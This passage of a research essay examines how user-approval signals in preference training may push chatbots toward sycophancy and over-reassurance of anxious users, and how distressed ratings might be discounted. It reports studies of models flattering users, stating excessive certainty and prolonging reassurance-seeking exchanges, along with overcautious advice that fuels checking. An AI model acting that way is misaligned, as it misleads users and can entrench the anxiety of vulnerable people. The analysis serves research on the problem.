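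Adding a new signal can change which answers training favours, even if the old signal stays the same. In an invented example, the main reward scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, while user feedback scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. If the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, the frank answer leads by 0.4 points (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2). If they are 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer leads by 0.2, so training pushes the assistant towards flattery although neither signal's scores have changed.

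OpenAI's tests missed the problem. The results of its automatic tests of behaviour looked good, but none of those it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Its safety tests mainly covered direct harm by malicious users. In the A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly worried about its tone and style. OpenAI chose to rely on the users' approval over the testers' impressions and released the update.

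So users' approval affected the model twice, first as a reward and then as a reason to release it.

By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and planned to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It later promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the A/B test results were good.

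The episode is the strongest public evidence for the third claim in the argument, that users' approval is used in training. It is weaker evidence for the fourth, that training amplifies what the signals reward, because OpenAI changed several things at once and has not published a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the thumbs ratings. OpenAI also has not said whether anxious users' ratings had any special influence.

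Flattery was easy to spot, and people complained about it in public within days, so its quick correction gives little reason to expect the same for false reassurance. Someone who gets a soothing answer about ALS sees nothing wrong with it to post about. If they complain the next day, it will probably be about their leg rather than the answer.

### Do people rate sycophantic answers higher?

Randomized experiments can separate the effect of an answer from the kind of person who asks for it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three such experiments with 2,405 people in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. In two, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read an answer that either took their side or did not. In the third, 800 people talked to a chatbot for eight rounds about a real quarrel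 of their own.

Participants rated the answers that took their side 9–15% higher for quality. In the first and third experiments, they also trusted the chatbot more and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again. In the live chats, talking to the sycophantic chatbot made people consider themselves 25% more in the right and left them 10% less willing to apologise or make amends.

Cheng and colleagues define sycophancy broadly enough to include over-reassurance. When a user says "I think I did something wrong" and the assistant replies "You did what's right for you", they count the reply as sycophantic, even though it contradicts the user.

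The experiments had no neutral chatbot, however, because the researchers had tried neutral answers and found that people often read them as approval. They instead told the other chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the gap in ratings must therefore come from people's dislike of being condemned, and a 9% gap in the live chats is small for such an extreme contrast.

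Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, included a neutral chatbot. It presented several perspectives, and a second pass by the model removed any remaining validation from its answers. In one experiment, 391 people discussed a personal problem with either this chatbot or a sycophantic one. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot rated it 0.54 standard deviations higher for emotional support and 0.39 higher for certainty, meaning confidence and clarity about what to do next, but no higher for information.

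In another study, 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without knowing which was which. Asked which they most wanted to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. They mostly said that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than people who chose the other chatbots to say that theirs gave the most useful advice. A developer who asked about usefulness would therefore have learned something different from one who counted which chatbot people went back to.

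But 45.4% chose one of the other two, so the preference is far from universal. There is also evidence that it levels off. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini one of three sets of instructions (to put accuracy first, to be gently sycophantic or to be extremely sycophantic) or left it as it was. In a test where a user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the four versions differed enormously in how often they ended up right. When 200 people discussed topics such as a four-day working week with one of the versions, the ratings differed much less:

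| Version | Right answers under pressure | What users' ratings showed |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% | Less respectful and less satisfying than every other version |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | Highest average satisfaction and trust |
| Gently sycophantic | 44.7% | No significant difference from the version without instructions |
| Extremely sycophantic | 8.7% | No significant difference from the version without instructions |

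Average satisfaction was 3.76 out of 5 for the accuracy-first version and 4.41 for the ordinary one. Using these ratings as a reward would do little to make the ordinary model more sycophantic, but would work against any attempt to make the model more accurate. Ratings could similarly work against a developer's attempt to teach an assistant to give measured answers about symptoms.

Naveed and Fain point out that their instructions changed the assistant's manner as well as its willingness to disagree. People may have disliked the accurate version's manner rather than its accuracy. If so, they could rate a warm answer that admits uncertainty as highly as a falsely certain one.

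People can recognise sycophancy when asked about it. In an experiment for *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated the more sycophantic chatbots 2.3 standard deviations higher on sycophancy than the others. But people may not mention sycophancy when they describe a chatbot in their own words. Cheng and colleagues' participants called the sycophantic chatbot "objective" or "fair" about as often as they did the disapproving one.

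### Three weeks of sycophantic advice

The longest of these experiments followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Ibrahim and colleagues assigned each person to the sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations about personal matters. Many of the suggested topics involved a questionable decision, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship.

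People who used the sycophantic chatbot consistently felt better after a conversation than people who used the neutral one, but their emotional well-being over the study was no better. They spent just as much time with other people but were slightly less satisfied with those interactions (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7). By the end of the study, they were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to friends and family.

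Users felt better after each conversation but had no lasting gain, which looks a little like the reassurance cycle. It isn't evidence of the cycle, because nobody measured whether a particular worry came back between conversations, and the effects were small. A user with health anxiety whose husband is tired of reassuring her might still recognise the result, since the chatbot became more attractive compared with people without making users feel better overall.

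### Whether anxious people rate differently

None of this shows that fear makes people favour relief, which is the argument's first claim. No study of AI assistants appears to break down ratings by the user's anxiety.

The nearest result is in the appendix to the 2025 preprint of the quarrel experiments, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, where Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured neuroticism, a personality trait that includes a tendency to worry. Neuroticism did not significantly affect how much people's ratings rose when the chatbot took their side. This is weak evidence against the claim that anxious people are especially easy to please. But the questionnaire had only ten items for five traits, and the participants were discussing a past quarrel rather than a present fear, so even those prone to worry may not have been anxious at the time.

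Ibrahim and colleagues found that the effects did not depend on people's social ties, agreeableness or trust in AI, but they did not test anxiety. *Development and Evaluation of HopeBot* (2025), which describes a chatbot that screens people for depression, found no significant link between users' ratings and how depressed they were. Depression often accompanies anxiety but doesn't create the same demand for certainty.

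Research on older tools suggests that anxious people might even give lower ratings. *The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment* (2025) cites a 2016 study in which people with high health anxiety felt more anxious after checking their symptoms online, while people with low health anxiety felt relieved. The result may not carry over to assistants, because web pages that list alarming diseases are very different from an assistant that says "You do not have ALS". Still, it suggests that anxious users could rate a frightening answer down as strongly as they rate a soothing one up.

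The same paper cites work by Wetzel and colleagues in which more than half of symptom-checking app users scored above the clinical cutoff on a health anxiety questionnaire. If the same is true of people who ask chatbots about symptoms, the earlier example, in which anxious users supplied 40% of the comparisons, would understate their share of this part of the training data.

A developer could check much of this without a new experiment. Anthropic has already graded half a million rated conversations for vulnerability. It could grade the ones about symptoms for signs of health anxiety and for how certain Claude's answers were, then check whether greater certainty raises the thumbs-up rate more among anxious users than among calm ones.

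## How current chatbots answer people who seek reassurance

Outsiders can send chatbots the questions that anxious people ask and examine the answers, although they cannot see the ratings that companies hold. In one test from July 2026, four models expressed excessive certainty in 68% to 98% of their answers to people seeking reassurance. There is much less evidence on whether such answers leave people more anxious, and almost none on whether preference training causes models to give them.

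### Over-reassurance and sycophancy

Tests of whether a chatbot agrees with the user can miss over-reassurance, because a reassuring answer such as "you do not have cancer" contradicts the user's fear. Agreeing with the user can make the fear worse. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* (Zaboski, Sugino and King, 2026) gives the example of a patient who asks whether touching a door handle could have infected them with HIV. A sycophantic chatbot might take the fear at face value and list unlikely ways the infection could have happened, in a soothing tone. An over-reassuring chatbot would answer no every time the patient asks.

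The two faults also seem to vary separately in practice. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, collected about 9,000 answers from GPT-5.6 to Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice. Two other language models graded the answers for nine behaviours, which fell into three groups:

- soothing, such as calming the person or calling their feelings understandable;
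- reframing, such as offering another way to see the situation;
- endorsing, such as agreeing with the person about what happened or who was to blame.

Soothing and endorsing were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.04, so a developer who measured only agreement would learn almost nothing about how much comfort a model gives. However, a model can comfort someone without over-reassuring them.

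### 360 requests for reassurance

Wang (2026) tested reassurance directly in *Dynamics of Reassurance-Seeking in Human–LLM Interaction*, a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University. Wang searched Reddit for phrases such as "please reassure me" and "my doctor said but" and found about 1,900 posts. GPT-5.4 picked out 959 whose writers wanted reassurance rather than new information or a chance to vent. Three people checked 100 of the posts and agreed with GPT-5.4 about as well as they agreed with each other.

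Wang turned 360 of these posts into prompts, a third about threats to health or safety, a third about decisions, and a third about relationships and self-worth. Four models answered each prompt once, and GPT-5.4 judged whether each answer showed any of eight behaviours. Wang expected the first four in the table to keep the reassurance cycle going and the other four to interrupt it.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen-3.6 | Gemma-4 |
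|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives excessive certainty | 82% | 68% | 98% | 96% |
| Tells the user what to conclude or do | 78% | 61% | 99% | 93% |
| Prolongs the exchange | 91% | 69% | 3% | 1% |
| Treats the fear, guilt or anger as justified | 23% | 35% | 46% | 32% |
| Admits uncertainty or limits | 53% | 38% | 17% | 24% |
| Helps the user reason for themselves | 51% | 46% | 26% | 34% |
| Points out the reassurance-seeking | 20% | 38% | 19% | 23% |
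| Steers the user towards coping with anxiety | 51% | 29% | 56% | 52% |

All four models treated the user's fear as justified, the behaviour closest to sycophancy, much less often than they expressed excessive certainty. The open-weight models, Qwen-3.6 and Gemma-4, tended to give a firm verdict and stop. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 hedged more often but usually kept the conversation going.

A 21-year-old who was terrified of ALS asked GPT-5.4 for reassurance that thinking about the disease couldn't cause it. GPT-5.4 said that it couldn't, advised a single appointment with a doctor, and suggested slow breathing or a walk. It also gave a good description of the cycle of health anxiety, in which reassurance "helps for a moment" and then the person wants more. But it then invited the user to continue that cycle by offering to go through the scariest symptoms to see "whether they fit anxiety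 more than ALS".

The same answer shows a weakness in the grading. The judge marked its opening as excessive certainty, but thinking about ALS cannot cause the disease, so some of the 82% may be accurate answers stated firmly. The label for prolonging the exchange is also broad. It covered a case where a user wanted to hear that leaving a ten-year relationship was not a mistake, and Claude asked, "What does your gut tell you when you're completely quiet?" That question arguably returns the decision to the user.

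Nobody checked the judge's verdicts on the answers against human ones. GPT-5.4 also judged its own answers and could have favored their style. Although it found more excessive certainty in its own answers than in Claude's and rated itself worst for prolonging exchanges, such a bias could still have widened the gap between the closed and open-weight models.

Two gaps in the design matter more for the argument about anxious users. Wang tested only first replies, so the thesis doesn't show what a model does when the same person comes back with the same fear. Wang also didn't test calm versions of the prompts, so a model that gives everyone too much certainty would score just as badly as one that does so only when the user sounds afraid.

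### Longer conversations and newer models

In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) used a language model to try to provoke unsafe answers from nine chatbots. The model played users with one of five vulnerabilities, including OCD, and one of six aims, including getting reassurance. There were 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges each. Another model scored the chatbots' behaviour from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

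Of the five groups of simulated users, chatbots behaved least concerningly with those who had OCD. Of the six aims users had, seeking reassurance led to the least concerning behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an average concern score of 1.02, close to the lowest possible. GPT-5 came next at 3.02, and Grok 4 scored worst. Newer versions generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. The chatbots' behaviour became more concerning as conversations went on, though more slowly with OCD than with mania or psychosis.

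These results can be reconciled with Wang's because the score put harms of very different severity on one scale. The scale had to cover encouraging self-harm and helping someone in a manic state plan something reckless, and saying "you'll be fine" counts for very little by comparison. Weilnhammer and colleagues also looked at how 13 measures of risk varied together. Most of the variation was along one dimension, from good therapeutic behaviour to sycophancy, reinforcement of false beliefs and help with risky plans. A second, much smaller dimension separated reassurance, avoidance and dependence from overt harm. The OCD conversations were low on the first dimension but leaned towards the reassurance end of the second. A chatbot can therefore get a good overall score while reassuring people a great deal.

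*Auditing Support Strategies in LLMs through Grounded Multi-Turn Social Simulation* (2026), another simulation study, found that when users were more distressed, the model affirmed and reassured them more and referred them to other sources of help more often (by 8.7 percentage points), but explained and taught skills less. Yet in the studies of doctors, the reassurance that lasted usually came with an explanation. The result also shows that a model can detect distress in a conversation and change its answers in response. If frightened users rewarded certainty, training could teach the model to offer them more of it.

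Newer models are not better on every measure. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* gives GPT-4.1 a score of 9.0 for holding back advice and the newer GPT-5 only 4.5, though only in the scenario about the teacher with a lump near her collarbone, who wanted company and no problem-solving. Chi and colleagues tested GPT-5.6, which is more recent than any model in these tests of reassurance, but they looked only at its first replies and didn't grade how certain they were. None of these studies shows how the newest models of late 2026 respond when someone asks about the same twitch for the fifth time.

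### Too much caution

*The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment* argues that chatbots can also frighten anxious people by being too careful. In August 2025, the researchers put 21 questions to ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Qwen model through their ordinary websites. The questions were based on the worries of two of the researchers, who have or have had OCD. They looked for faults such as sending people to the doctor unnecessarily, telling them to monitor unlikely symptoms and dwelling on the worst case. They treated direct reassurance as neutral, because it may bring relief now but hinder recovery later.

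The paper also cites work by Wong and colleagues on two AI search tools, Google's AI Overview and Perplexity. When users asked about complications of medical procedures, no more than 5% of the tools' answers described the complications as rare. Answers that leave this out can alarm people even when they are correct.

An answer that one study credits can be a poor one by another study's standards. Wang's judge gave GPT-5.4 credit for advising the person who feared ALS to see a doctor. One of the questions in *The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment* comes from someone whose chest pain doctors have already checked more than 20 times and found benign. For that person, "see a doctor to be safe" starts another round of checking. Raters can also disagree when they apply the same definitions. Two who tagged the same ten answers agreed no better than chance on which ones reinforced "what if" thinking.

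A good answer depends on what the person has already done about the worry. A man with a twitching calf who has not seen anyone about it needs to know which signs mean he should see a doctor. If three neurologists had already examined him, he would need a different answer. A chatbot can tell these cases apart only if he mentions the neurologists or it remembers them from an earlier chat.

### What anxious users report

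Barkhuff (2026), in *Reassurance Robots*, analysed 100 posts about AI from a Reddit forum for people with OCD. In 31, people described using AI for compulsions, including seeking reassurance, confessing and handing over decisions. Barkhuff reworded every quotation to protect the writers. One asked, "How do I stop using AI for reassurance?" Another now took their strange thoughts to ChatGPT instead of to friends, and thought those friends believed they were better. A third found ChatGPT harder to give up than Google because it would go into the specifics of any fear.

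ChatGPT did not respond to everyone the same way. One person said it had stopped answering their reassurance questions, while another said AI had encouraged their compulsions. These accounts show that the pattern exists but not how common it is, because they come from people who chose to write about AI on one forum, the site's search tool ranked them by relevance, and a single researcher coded them.

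*Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult* (Armstrong, 2026) describes "Hailey", a patient in her mid-twenties with generalized anxiety disorder and depression. She started using ChatGPT in 2024 because her boss suggested it for emails to customers. Two years later she was asking it whether a new boyfriend was losing interest, whether she would get into graduate school and whether a message sounded aggressive. After each revision she would ask, "How about now?" She used it many times on days when she felt uncertain, but could go days without it when she was calmer.

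Hailey felt more confident just after using ChatGPT but less confident in her own judgement over time. Asking it to predict the outcomes of her applications made her more distressed, yet she found it hard to stop. Her return visits were weak evidence that the answers were helping, but an engagement signal would have counted them as approval.

She also knew about sycophancy and tried to prevent it by telling ChatGPT not to "sugarcoat" its answers and asking, "Are you just saying that?" When it opened with a warning that the answer would be hard to read, she trusted the answer more, but then asked for confirmation again. The blunter tone did not reduce her need for certainty and may have made the reassurance more convincing.

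Armstrong says a single case cannot show that ChatGPT caused any of this. Hailey had doubted herself and sought reassurance from other people long before she used it. She also didn't have health anxiety, and most of her questions were about work and relationships.

To explain such cases, Golden and Aboujaoude (2026) argue in *npj Digital Medicine* that repeated chats reinforce avoidance. Salkovskis and Warwick had classed reassurance-seeking as avoidance in 1986. The 2026 proposal rests on clinical observation and early research. Aboujaoude, who works with OCD patients at Stanford, told Stephanie Hepburn in an interview that the problem had become more evident in the clinic over the previous six to ten months. Two Dublin psychiatrists, Friars and Flynn (2025), raise the same concern in their letter *Generative AI and reassurance-seeking in OCD* and note that chatbots give none of the social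 cues that "enough is enough".

Zaboski and colleagues point out that no study has tested whether reassurance from AI weakens the learning that exposure therapy depends on, in which patients face what they fear without doing anything to make themselves feel safe. They suggest varying how fast, certain and specific an answer is, and how often the patient can get it again, while keeping the source the same. If a chatbot's reassurance does special harm, these properties should explain it, and a person who answered the same way should do as much harm.

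The University of Florida's *Turning to AI for health answers may signal anxiety, depression* (2026) reports on data from nearly 100,000 young adults. Those who asked AI about their health had 52% greater odds of screening positive for anxiety. About 52% of them screened positive, compared with about 43% of the rest.

Causation could run either way, since worried people have more reason to ask. Illness could also explain part of the difference, because it gives people both questions and fears, and the university doesn't list it among the factors the researchers accounted for. The data are from 2023 and 2024, when fewer people used these tools. Still, the survey supports the assumption that anxious people make up a large share of those who bring health questions to AI.

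### Evidence that chatbots help, or at least do no harm

Some people with OCD say that chatbots calm them. One poster in Barkhuff's sample expected to be downvoted for saying that asking AI for reassurance "always helps" to end a spiral. Another said that confessing to ChatGPT had helped a lot, but then began to worry about who could read the chats. Either short-lived relief or lasting improvement could lead people to write such posts, and nobody followed up with these posters to find out which they had experienced.

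Mokhtar, Wang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 adults with OCD in 2024 for *Perspectives of Individuals With Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder on the Role of Artificial Intelligence*. The participants valued the empathy and reassurance they got from clinicians and felt that AI could not replicate it. Many were happy for AI to help with monitoring symptoms or paperwork. This is a reason to doubt that everyone with the disorder finds chatbots an irresistible source of reassurance, although the interviews were mainly about health care, not about asking a chatbot for comfort.

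There is better evidence for chatbots built as therapy. Mokhtar and colleagues cite research in which such tools reduced anxiety, stress and depression, particularly in adolescents and young adults. One of the first was Woebot, which delivers cognitive behavioural therapy. In a two-week randomized trial that Chi and colleagues describe, people who used Woebot reported fewer symptoms of depression. But Woebot followed a structured programme, while a general assistant answers whatever the user asks, even if it's the same question again and again. The trials therefore provide little evidence about how general assistants affect anxious users.

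Studies that followed people over time are the most direct evidence against the idea that chatbots make people anxious. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026) reviews one such study of Chinese adolescents. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health later. Wanting to escape from feelings and wanting social connection mediated the link.

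*Perceived artificial intelligence dependence and anxiety symptoms among university students* (2026) reports a similar result from a study that surveyed students three times. Dependence on AI had no significant direct association with later anxiety. A tendency to avoid unpleasant feelings was strongly associated with later anxiety, but dependence on AI and digital literacy together explained only 2.5% of the variation in that tendency. This is the weaker of the two studies because the researchers did not measure the students' symptoms at the start.

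Both results fit the first claim in the argument, that fear drives people towards whatever offers relief. They count against a general claim that relying on AI makes young people more anxious. But neither study looked separately at people who repeatedly ask for reassurance about the same fear. If the harm is limited to the few per cent of users who have OCD or severe health anxiety, an average over all adolescents or students could easily hide it.

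### Why these answers don't prove that preference training is to blame

A model could learn to over-reassure without training on human ratings. People often comfort each other online, and Barkhuff cites a 2025 analysis of an OCD forum that found members seeking and giving reassurance in many posts and comments. A model that has learned from such text may tell a frightened user "you're fine" even before preference training.

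Developers then train the model on examples of helpful answers, and a helpful answer to most questions is direct. Someone who asks for the capital of Peru wants a name without caveats. A model that applies the same directness to "Do I have ALS?" will sound too sure, even if no anxious person ever rated its answers.

Instructions also affect how a model responds to upset people, so two companies could make the same model respond differently by adding one sentence each. Chi and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 each post three times, once with no special instructions, once told it was the writer's close friend, and once told it was the writer's therapist. Both roles made it more soothing. Compared with no instructions, it endorsed the writer's view of events more as a friend (by 0.21 standard deviations) and less as a therapist (by 0.10).

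Product design also matters. Search engines now show AI answers automatically, and one person in Barkhuff's sample said these had drawn them into new obsessions even though they hadn't asked for reassurance. A company may also have its assistant end each answer with an offer of more help. In Wang's test, GPT-5.4 prolonged the exchange in 91% of its answers and Gemma-4 in 1%. All four models tested have presumably had some form of preference training, so such training doesn't automatically produce this behavior. The difference could come from what each company rewarded, the example answers it wrote or the style it asked for.

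Ratings may not favour the more indulgent answer. Chi and colleagues asked 94 adults to rate some of the answers for helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 4. The friend's answers scored 2.87 on average, the therapist's 2.78 and the ordinary ones 2.73. Training on such ratings would do little to make the model more like the friend. It would also do little to stop the model endorsing people's fears or grievances, because these raters noticed only 18 of 30 instances of endorsement that two clinically trained raters had both identified. Preference training might therefore leave in place a habit of endorsement that it did not create. However, the raters were reading strangers' posts, and a frightened person might rate the answers differently.

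The overcautious answers also suggest that user approval is not the only influence on chatbots, since a model trained purely to please frightened people probably wouldn't keep telling them to see a doctor. *The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment* suggests that developers may be protecting themselves from liability. If so, chatbots' answers about health are a compromise between several pressures, and readers can't tell from the answers how strong each one is.

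### A comparison that could separate the causes

A developer could find out which stage of training, if any, makes a model overstate its certainty to frightened users by testing the model after each stage. Researchers would write a few hundred worries about symptoms, each in a calm and a frightened version with the same medical facts. They would send these to the model, with the same instructions each time, after pretraining, after training on example answers, and after preference training. A freshly pretrained model only continues text, so it would first need a few sample exchanges to imitate. Doctors could then count the answers that claimed more certainty than the facts allow.

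If the model already over-reassured before preference training, the main cause would be the text or examples it had already been trained on. If the problem appeared only when the researchers added the product's instructions, the cause would be product design. If over-reassurance increased sharply after preference training, that would suggest the ratings were the cause, but it wouldn't show that fear influenced them, since calm people may like certainty too.

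To test the role of fear, the researchers would run the last stage of training twice from the same starting point, once with calm people's ratings and once with frightened people's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model trained on calm people's ratings over-reassures in 40% of its answers to calm messages and 45% of its answers to frightened ones, and the model trained on frightened people's ratings does so in 42% and 75%. The gap between the two kinds of message grows from 5 percentage points to 33. Because the other causes are the same for both models, the extra 28 points would be how much more the frightened people's ratings increase over-reassurance for frightened users than for calm ones.

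Outsiders could do part of this with open-weight models whose developers have published both the pretrained and finished versions. They could also run the preference stage themselves, as Williams and colleagues did with simulated users. But they lack a large set of ratings from real people who were frightened at the time, and the companies that run the chatbots are the ones in a position to collect it.

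## Giving less weight to ratings made in distress

If frightened people's ratings push training towards over-reassurance, a developer could discount those ratings by giving them less weight, filtering them out or replacing them. Sharma and colleagues give a reason to do this, warning that users' favourable ratings of risky conversations could create bad incentives if developers train preference models on those ratings.

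Nobody appears to have published a test of giving less weight to distressed users' ratings. The closest methods deal with raters who are careless, unsure or inconsistent, and some of these methods would backfire if a developer applied them to ratings made in fear.

### Detecting distress and setting a weight

A developer would first have to detect distress. A classifier could flag phrases such as "I'm terrified" or "please just tell me". It could also flag repeated questions, which are a better guide to whether fear explains the rating. A man describing crushing chest pain for the first time may be as frightened as one asking about the same twitch for the fifth time, but he has more reason to judge the answer on its merits. The app could instead ask people how anxious they feel when they rate an answer. That avoids having to infer their anxiety, but many people would skip the question.

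A distress label should apply to the conversation rather than the user, because a person's distress can change within hours. In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) compared psychological profiles of posts that 1,667 Reddit users had each written in three different forums. Differences among posts by the same person accounted for 72% to 74% of the variation in the profiles. That figure includes measurement error, and a language model inferred the profiles from the text, but the result still suggests that a permanent "anxious user" tag would often be wrong.

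The developer then gives each comparison a weight, w, which is 1 for an ordinary comparison and lower for one made in distress. Training multiplies that comparison's term in the reward model's loss by its weight:

loss = −Σ wᵢ log σ(r_chosen,i − r_rejected,i)

In the earlier invented example, anxious users supply 40% of the comparisons and choose the certain answer, A, 90% of the time. Calm users choose it 30% of the time. If the reward model can't tell the two groups apart, it fits A's share of the weighted comparisons:

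(0.4w × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3) / (0.4w + 0.6)

The measured answer wins overall once w falls below 0.75. The last column of the table again assumes that β is 0.5 and that the starting model gives each answer half the time.

| Weight on anxious users' comparisons | Share won by the certain answer | How often the best policy gives it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 58% |
| 0.75 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 40% |
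| 0.25 | 39% | 28% |
| 0 | 30% | 16% |

The formula doesn't determine the right weight. One defensible choice is 1/6, because anxious users in the example ask six times as often as calm ones, so this weight gives every user equal influence. The certain answer's share is then 36%. The developer could get the same result without detecting distress, by dividing each comparison's weight by the number of comparisons that user supplied. This would also reduce the influence of someone with a chronic illness who has good reason to ask many questions.

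### Methods built for unreliable raters

Of the proposals closest to discounting, only Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's concerns distress itself, specifically that of paid annotators. They want companies to audit annotators' choices using records such as session length, the gaps between judgements and the share of recent prompts about subjects like abuse or self-harm. They predict that annotators under strain will increasingly favour answers that immediately validate the person and put off any advice. They offer no weighting scheme, but suggest that psychological support, fair pay and limits on exposure might make the data more reliable.

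The other methods weight ratings by reliability or confidence and would need to be adapted for distress. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the weight w. Several annotators judge each pair of answers. The method alternates between estimating how reliable each annotator is and estimating which answer is probably better, until both estimates settle. It then multiplies that pair's loss by a weight based on how much the reliable annotators agree. If five annotators are equally reliable and the scaling constant is 1, a 5–0 vote gets a weight of 0.88 and a 3–2 vote gets 0.51.

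A chat user usually rates an answer alone, so there is no agreement between raters to measure. Even with several raters, the method treats agreement as a sign of quality, so five frightened people who all chose "You do not have ALS" would get the highest weight.

There is also a precedent for using self-report. In *Vibrotactile Preference Learning* (Zhang, Dao and colleagues, 2026), 13 people compared pairs of vibrations from a game controller and rated their confidence in each choice from 1 to 5. The method assumed much more random noise in the unsure choices. Under its assumptions, if the true difference in appeal between two vibrations was 1 unit, a person would pick the better one about 54% of the time at the lowest confidence level and about 72% at the middle level. But confidence is the wrong thing to ask a frightened person about, because someone like the man with the twitching calf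 may be completely sure that he wants to hear "no".

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) describes a method that needs neither several raters nor self-report. It gives each comparison its own reliability weight, which has a different meaning from w. At a weight of 1, training uses the label as given; at 1/2, the label has no effect; and at 0, training reverses the label. The method starts with an ordinary DPO fit, lowers the weights of comparisons that strongly contradict the fitted model, and trains again. In a language-model experiment with 10–30% of the labels deliberately flipped, the method's results did not get worse as that share grew.

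Discounting labels that stand out works when most labels are right and the wrong ones are the outliers. But recognisably anxious users choose the certain answer over the measured one 90% of the time, so the labels that stand out come from the few who preferred the measured answer. The method could therefore discount the ratings the developer wants to keep.

Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on what can be learned from one rating. Suppose a label is equally likely to be genuine or reversed, and the true difference in reward between the answers is d. Even an observer who knows d will misclassify the label with probability at least 1/(1 + e^|d|). For a pair on which people split 54% to 46%, that minimum is 46%, hardly better than tossing a coin. A developer therefore can't tell from a single thumbs-up or choice whether it came from fear, and needs other evidence, such as the conversation.

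Treating fear as random noise can also increase anxious users' apparent preference for certainty. Random errors pull choices towards an even split, so correcting for them moves the estimate away from one. Suppose a developer assumes that fear reverses 5% of anxious users' choices at random. If these users choose the more certain answer, A, 90% of the time, the corrected preference for A is p, where 0.95p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.9, which makes p about 94%. A random-noise model doesn't account for the concern that fear pushes these users' choices in one direction.

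### Why the weight can change nothing

Simple weighting avoids that mistake, but it has a flaw of its own. The table above assumed that the reward model couldn't tell anxious users from calm ones. If it can, it learns a separate gap in reward, g, for anxious users' conversations, and only their comparisons affect that gap. The average loss on those comparisons is

w × [−0.9 log σ(g) − 0.1 log σ(−g)]

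The slope of this expression is w × (σ(g) − 0.9). For any weight above zero, the slope is zero when σ(g) = 0.9, so the best fit doesn't depend on w. The reward model still predicts that anxious users will choose the certain answer 90% of the time, and the best policy still gives it to them 99% of the time. Halving the weight halves the penalty for mispredicting these users' preferences, but mispredicting them has no offsetting benefit.

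Weighting can work when the weight varies among comparisons that the reward model can't tell apart. In an earlier variation on the example, the reward model picked out a set of comparisons in which 80% came from anxious users and the certain answer won 78% overall. If a detector relies on the same wording as the reward model and halves the weight of the whole set, the certain answer's share stays at 78%. If the developer halves the weight of only the anxious users' comparisons, that share falls to 70%. Singling out those comparisons requires information the reward model lacks, such as an answer to "How anxious do you feel?" or a record that the person came back at six. A detector that reads only the conversation may therefore add little, however accurate it is.

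The weight can also matter when there is other data about frightened users, because it then sets how much each source influences the reward model. Suppose clinicians read the same conversations and add 60 comparisons to the anxious users' 60, choosing the certain answer only 20% of the time. With equal weights, the certain answer wins 55% of the 120 comparisons. If the users' comparisons count for half as much, it wins 43%, and if they count for a quarter as much, 34%.

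A prior, meaning a built-in pull towards some default such as a small gap between answers, has a similar effect. Its strength usually stays fixed as the data grow, so it might outweigh 60 discounted comparisons but would have little influence against six million.

Weighting training examples has a related weakness in neural networks. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that the weights affect a network early in training, but that the effect fades with further passes through the data if the network can fit every example. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on images from four classes, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without weights, the network learned to distinguish the two rare classes only at step 183. With extra weight on those classes, it was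 learning all four at a similar rate by step 70. In their simplified model of this effect, training reaches the same final result with or without the weights.

So stopping training early could preserve some of the discount, because the reward model would learn more slowly from anxious users' comparisons and might not reach the full 90%. It would also have learned less about everything else those users need. In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, Wang and Chatterji (2021) attribute the fading of the weights' effect to the type of loss and show that a different type restores the effect. The standard loss for reward models is of the type they blame. But a different loss might not remove the flaw in the example, which arises even though the reward model fits proportions rather than individual choices. None of these three studies used preference data.

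### Dropping ratings, vetoing answers and hiding fear

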